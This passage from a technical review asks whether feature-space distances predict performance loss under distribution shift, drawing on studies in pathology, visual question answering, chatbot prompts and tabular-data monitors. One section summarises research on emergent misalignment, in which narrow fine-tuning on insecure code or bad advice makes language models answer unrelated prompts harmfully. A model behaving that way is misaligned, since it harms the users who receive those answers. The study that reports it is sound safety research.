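Normalisation doesn't fully explain the negative correlation between distance and error. When Bishi and colleagues standardised the readings before measuring the distance, the correlation across the 18 combinations of model and shift was still −0.56. Some periods are also easier to forecast than others. After they replaced the raw error with the model's advantage over a simple historical average, the correlation was close to zero (0.02). The weekend failure remained, and nearly all of it came from Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. A single distance for weekends would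 hide that difference even if distance predicted performance loss well.

### Studies in which distance tracked performance

The Fréchet distance did much better in another pathology study. In *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of a model to find breast-cancer metastases in slides of lymph nodes. The model splits a slide into patches and gives each one an attention score, which sets its weight in the final answer. The Fréchet Domain Distance averages the features of each slide's 64 highest-scoring patches into one vector, then applies the ordinary Fréchet formula to the vectors from two collections of slides.

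The target slides came from a hospital in another country, and the study also divided them by surgical procedure and by type of cancer. The distance had an average correlation of 0.70 with the drop in performance, while averaging all the patches instead gave 0.49. This makes sense if many patches contain tissue that hardly affects the diagnosis, because changes in those patches add to the distance with little effect on accuracy.

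Two features of the study probably make the correlation look stronger than it is. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues chose 64 patches because that number gave the best correlation on the same test data. Performance also fell most on the two smallest target groups, axillary nodes (141 slides) and lobular cancer (68 slides). Small samples inflate the Fréchet distance, so some of the correlation could come from the number of slides.

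In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) measured shift in visual question answering with the average Mahalanobis distance, using a full covariance matrix. They fine-tuned the vision-language model PaliGemma-3B on VQAv2 and tested it on nine other datasets. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with the distance computed from joint image-question embeddings, −0.74 with the image distance and −0.63 with the question distance. CV-VQA was the clear exception, with the smallest shift but an accuracy of 69%, compared with 86% on VQAv2.

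It is less clear that the shift caused the low accuracy. The correlation between distance and accuracy for joint embeddings was already −0.80 before any fine-tuning on VQAv2. The three datasets furthest from VQAv2 contain questions about text in the image, questions that require outside knowledge, or poor-quality photographs. Accuracy on these datasets was lowest both before and after fine-tuning, so a larger distance may mostly reflect harder questions. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that moving away from the training data lowers accuracy, though it is still useful to a team that only wants to know where accuracy will be low.

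Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a framework called LENS to study real chatbot prompts. They fine-tuned three language models on prompts from one period, group of users or region, then tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with an "oracle" trained on prompts from the same source as the test. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer, and the loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

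Their main measure of shift is MAUVE, which is based on clusters and equals 1 when there is no difference. They do not measure shift with any of the three distances. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Loss rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

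As the gap between training and test periods grew, MAUVE showed more shift and the loss rate tended to rise. This relationship did not hold across different kinds of shift. Of the three kinds, MAUVE showed the least shift between user groups and by far the most between regions, but their loss rates were almost the same.

The design of the experiment explains some of this. For the time shifts, the oracle's training pool includes the older months that the other model learned from, so the two models are similar. For the user and region shifts, the pools come from different groups, so the higher loss rates could partly reflect that difference rather than greater harm from the shift. The result over time is more reliable because all its comparisons use the same design.

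### Closer to the training data and worse behaved

Being close to the training data is a problem if the training data taught the model something bad. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that distance from the fine-tuning data predicts which questions are affected.

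They recorded each prompt's activations at a middle layer of the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning. A test prompt's distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the mean activation of the fine-tuning prompts. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 822 test prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

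Cosine distance from a mean is most similar to the Mahalanobis term, but it ignores the source's spread and the vectors' lengths. The correlation is also between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. If the relation is roughly linear with independent noise, a correlation of 0.73 between averages of 20 corresponds to only about 0.2 across single prompts. The distance is therefore much more informative about a group of prompts than about a single prompt.

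For the three fine-tuning datasets that contain bad advice, the correlation between distance and harmfulness is partly confounded because the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. With insecure code, there was no strong pattern of this kind, and the correlation still held.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues wrote the same material both as advice and as code, and training on the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions. This agrees with the main result, since code is further from those questions in the model's activations. When a system prompt told the original model to act evil, it gave many harmful answers, but they showed no consistent relation with distance, as expected if the relation comes from the fine-tuning data.

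The prediction failed when the changes to a prompt were small. Adding random tokens to the end of a question, or paraphrasing it, could change the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but the correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07. Li and colleagues then fitted a direction $v$ in activation space by regression on the harmfulness scores, and predicted the effect of each change from $(x-\mu)^\top v$, where $x$ is the prompt's activation and $\mu$ the mean for the fine-tuning data. The correlations rose to between 0.33 and 0.75. Both methods use the same activations and mean, but the fitted direction has a sign and gives weight only to movement that was associated with harmful answers. Fitting it requires scored answers from the fine-tuned model, which the plain distance does not.

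### Predictors that use the model's outputs

If harm depends on which movements affect the predictions, the predictions themselves are an obvious place to look. Guan and Zhou computed a confidence index for their two hospitals,

$$\mathrm{CDI}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-0.5\right|,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability of a tumour in image $i$. The index is 0 if the model is undecided about every image and 1 if it is always certain. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance dropped, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. Unlike all four measures of input shift, it separated the harmful shift from the harmless one.

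Xie and colleagues use the model's predictions in another way. Their dispersion score groups the target embeddings by predicted class and measures how far apart the groups lie:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j\,\|\mu_j-\bar\mu\|^2\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $m_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the size and mean of group $j$, and $\bar\mu$ is the overall mean. It needs no source data at all. On CIFAR-10-C, a straight line through the score explained 97% of the variation in accuracy. Because the $m_j$ are counts, doubling the number of images adds about 0.69 to the score, so the target sets must be the same size.

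In the two-feature example, the classifier's confidence is unaffected by the irrelevant feature, but it does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from wrong answers. Suppose the classifier gives class B a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.5)})$, where $x$ is the first feature. Average confidence is 99% on the source and correctly stays there when the second feature rises by 10. It falls to 87% when the first feature moves by 0.6 in either direction, although accuracy is 50% in one case and 100% in the other. When only the true boundary moves, confidence stays at 99% while accuracy halves.

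The difference in average confidence can also fail in practice. It did well on natural image shifts in experiments by Guillory and colleagues. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues tested it on the lymph-node slides, where its correlation with the drop in performance was −0.29, in the wrong direction, and varied widely between the ten models. They suggest overconfidence as a possible cause.

Nguyen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using TabPFN and TabICL, two general models for tabular data. They tested monitors on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. They ran each monitor on batches of 128 unlabelled examples, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms when there is no shift. The table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts.

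| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

CALD, the paper's own method, briefly retrains the model's last layers to keep giving the right answers on a few labelled source examples while contradicting its own predictions on the new batch. These two goals conflict more when the new batch is familiar, which keeps the loss on the labelled examples high, so CALD flags the batch as unfamiliar when that loss is unusually low.

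The plain Mahalanobis distance raised alarms on most of the benign shifts. One of them, in the Adult income data, improved accuracy by 9.4 points but set off the alarm every time. Using the model's own confidence detected harmful shifts as often as the best version of CALD and required no retraining, but it raised somewhat more false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift, which a team wouldn't have in practice, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. Even CALD raised alarms on almost half the benign shifts, though some of those were borderline, such as two with drops of 4.4 and 4.5 points.

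### One kind of shift or several

A small calculation shows when a distance can work. Suppose the whole target cloud moves by a vector $v$. If the movement is small and the right answer for each example stays the same, the change in the model's average loss is approximately

$$g^\top v=\|g\|\,\|v\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and $v$. The Fréchet term gives $\|v\|^2$ and contains no information about $\varphi$. If one kind of shift grows stronger, such as an image getting steadily darker, $v$ gets longer but keeps roughly the same direction. The loss then rises with the distance. If the targets include several kinds of shift, $\varphi$ differs between them, and a short movement can do more damage than a long one.

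| Study | Distance | What differed between targets | Did performance fall with distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Fréchet, maximum mean discrepancy | Type and severity of corruption | Not reliably |
| Baidya and colleagues | Fréchet | Language model that wrote the text | No |
| Guan and Zhou | Mahalanobis, Wasserstein and others | Hospital and scanner | At one hospital of two |
| Bishi and colleagues | 1-Wasserstein on raw readings | Day, hour and place | No |
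| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | Fréchet on selected patches | Patient group | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Average Mahalanobis | Dataset | Yes |
| Seegmiller and Preum | MAUVE and others | Months since training | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Cosine distance from the mean | Content of the prompt | Behaviour improved with distance |

The failures fit this account because each mixes kinds of shift. The clearest success with a single kind is the growing time gap between training and test prompts, where larger distances went with worse performance. That relation broke down when the comparison also included users and regions. The emergent-misalignment result is similar because each test compares all its prompts with one fine-tuning set, and the prompts differ mainly in how much they resemble that set.

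The pathology and picture-question results show strong correlations between distance and performance, even though both mix several kinds of shift. Differences in sample size and question difficulty may explain some of this, but perhaps not all. In pathology, restricting the distance to the patches that drive the diagnosis should also strengthen the correlation, because it removes changes in the representations that have little effect on the loss. Having one kind of shift at graded severity is therefore a good guide to when a distance can be trusted, but not a strict requirement.

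CIFAR-10-C would allow a direct test because it has 19 types of corruption at five levels each. One could fit a line of accuracy against distance for each type and another for all types together, then compare their errors on held-out levels. A team can do the same with its own labelled shifts. If the slopes are similar, one line is enough; otherwise, the distance is useful only when the team knows the type of shift. Using three distances, as FusionSQL's regression does, can distinguish some types, but not those that give the same three values. For a new target with an unknown type of shift, the team should also check the model's average confidence, which requires no extra data, and label a few dozen examples if that confidence disagrees with the accuracy predicted from distance.
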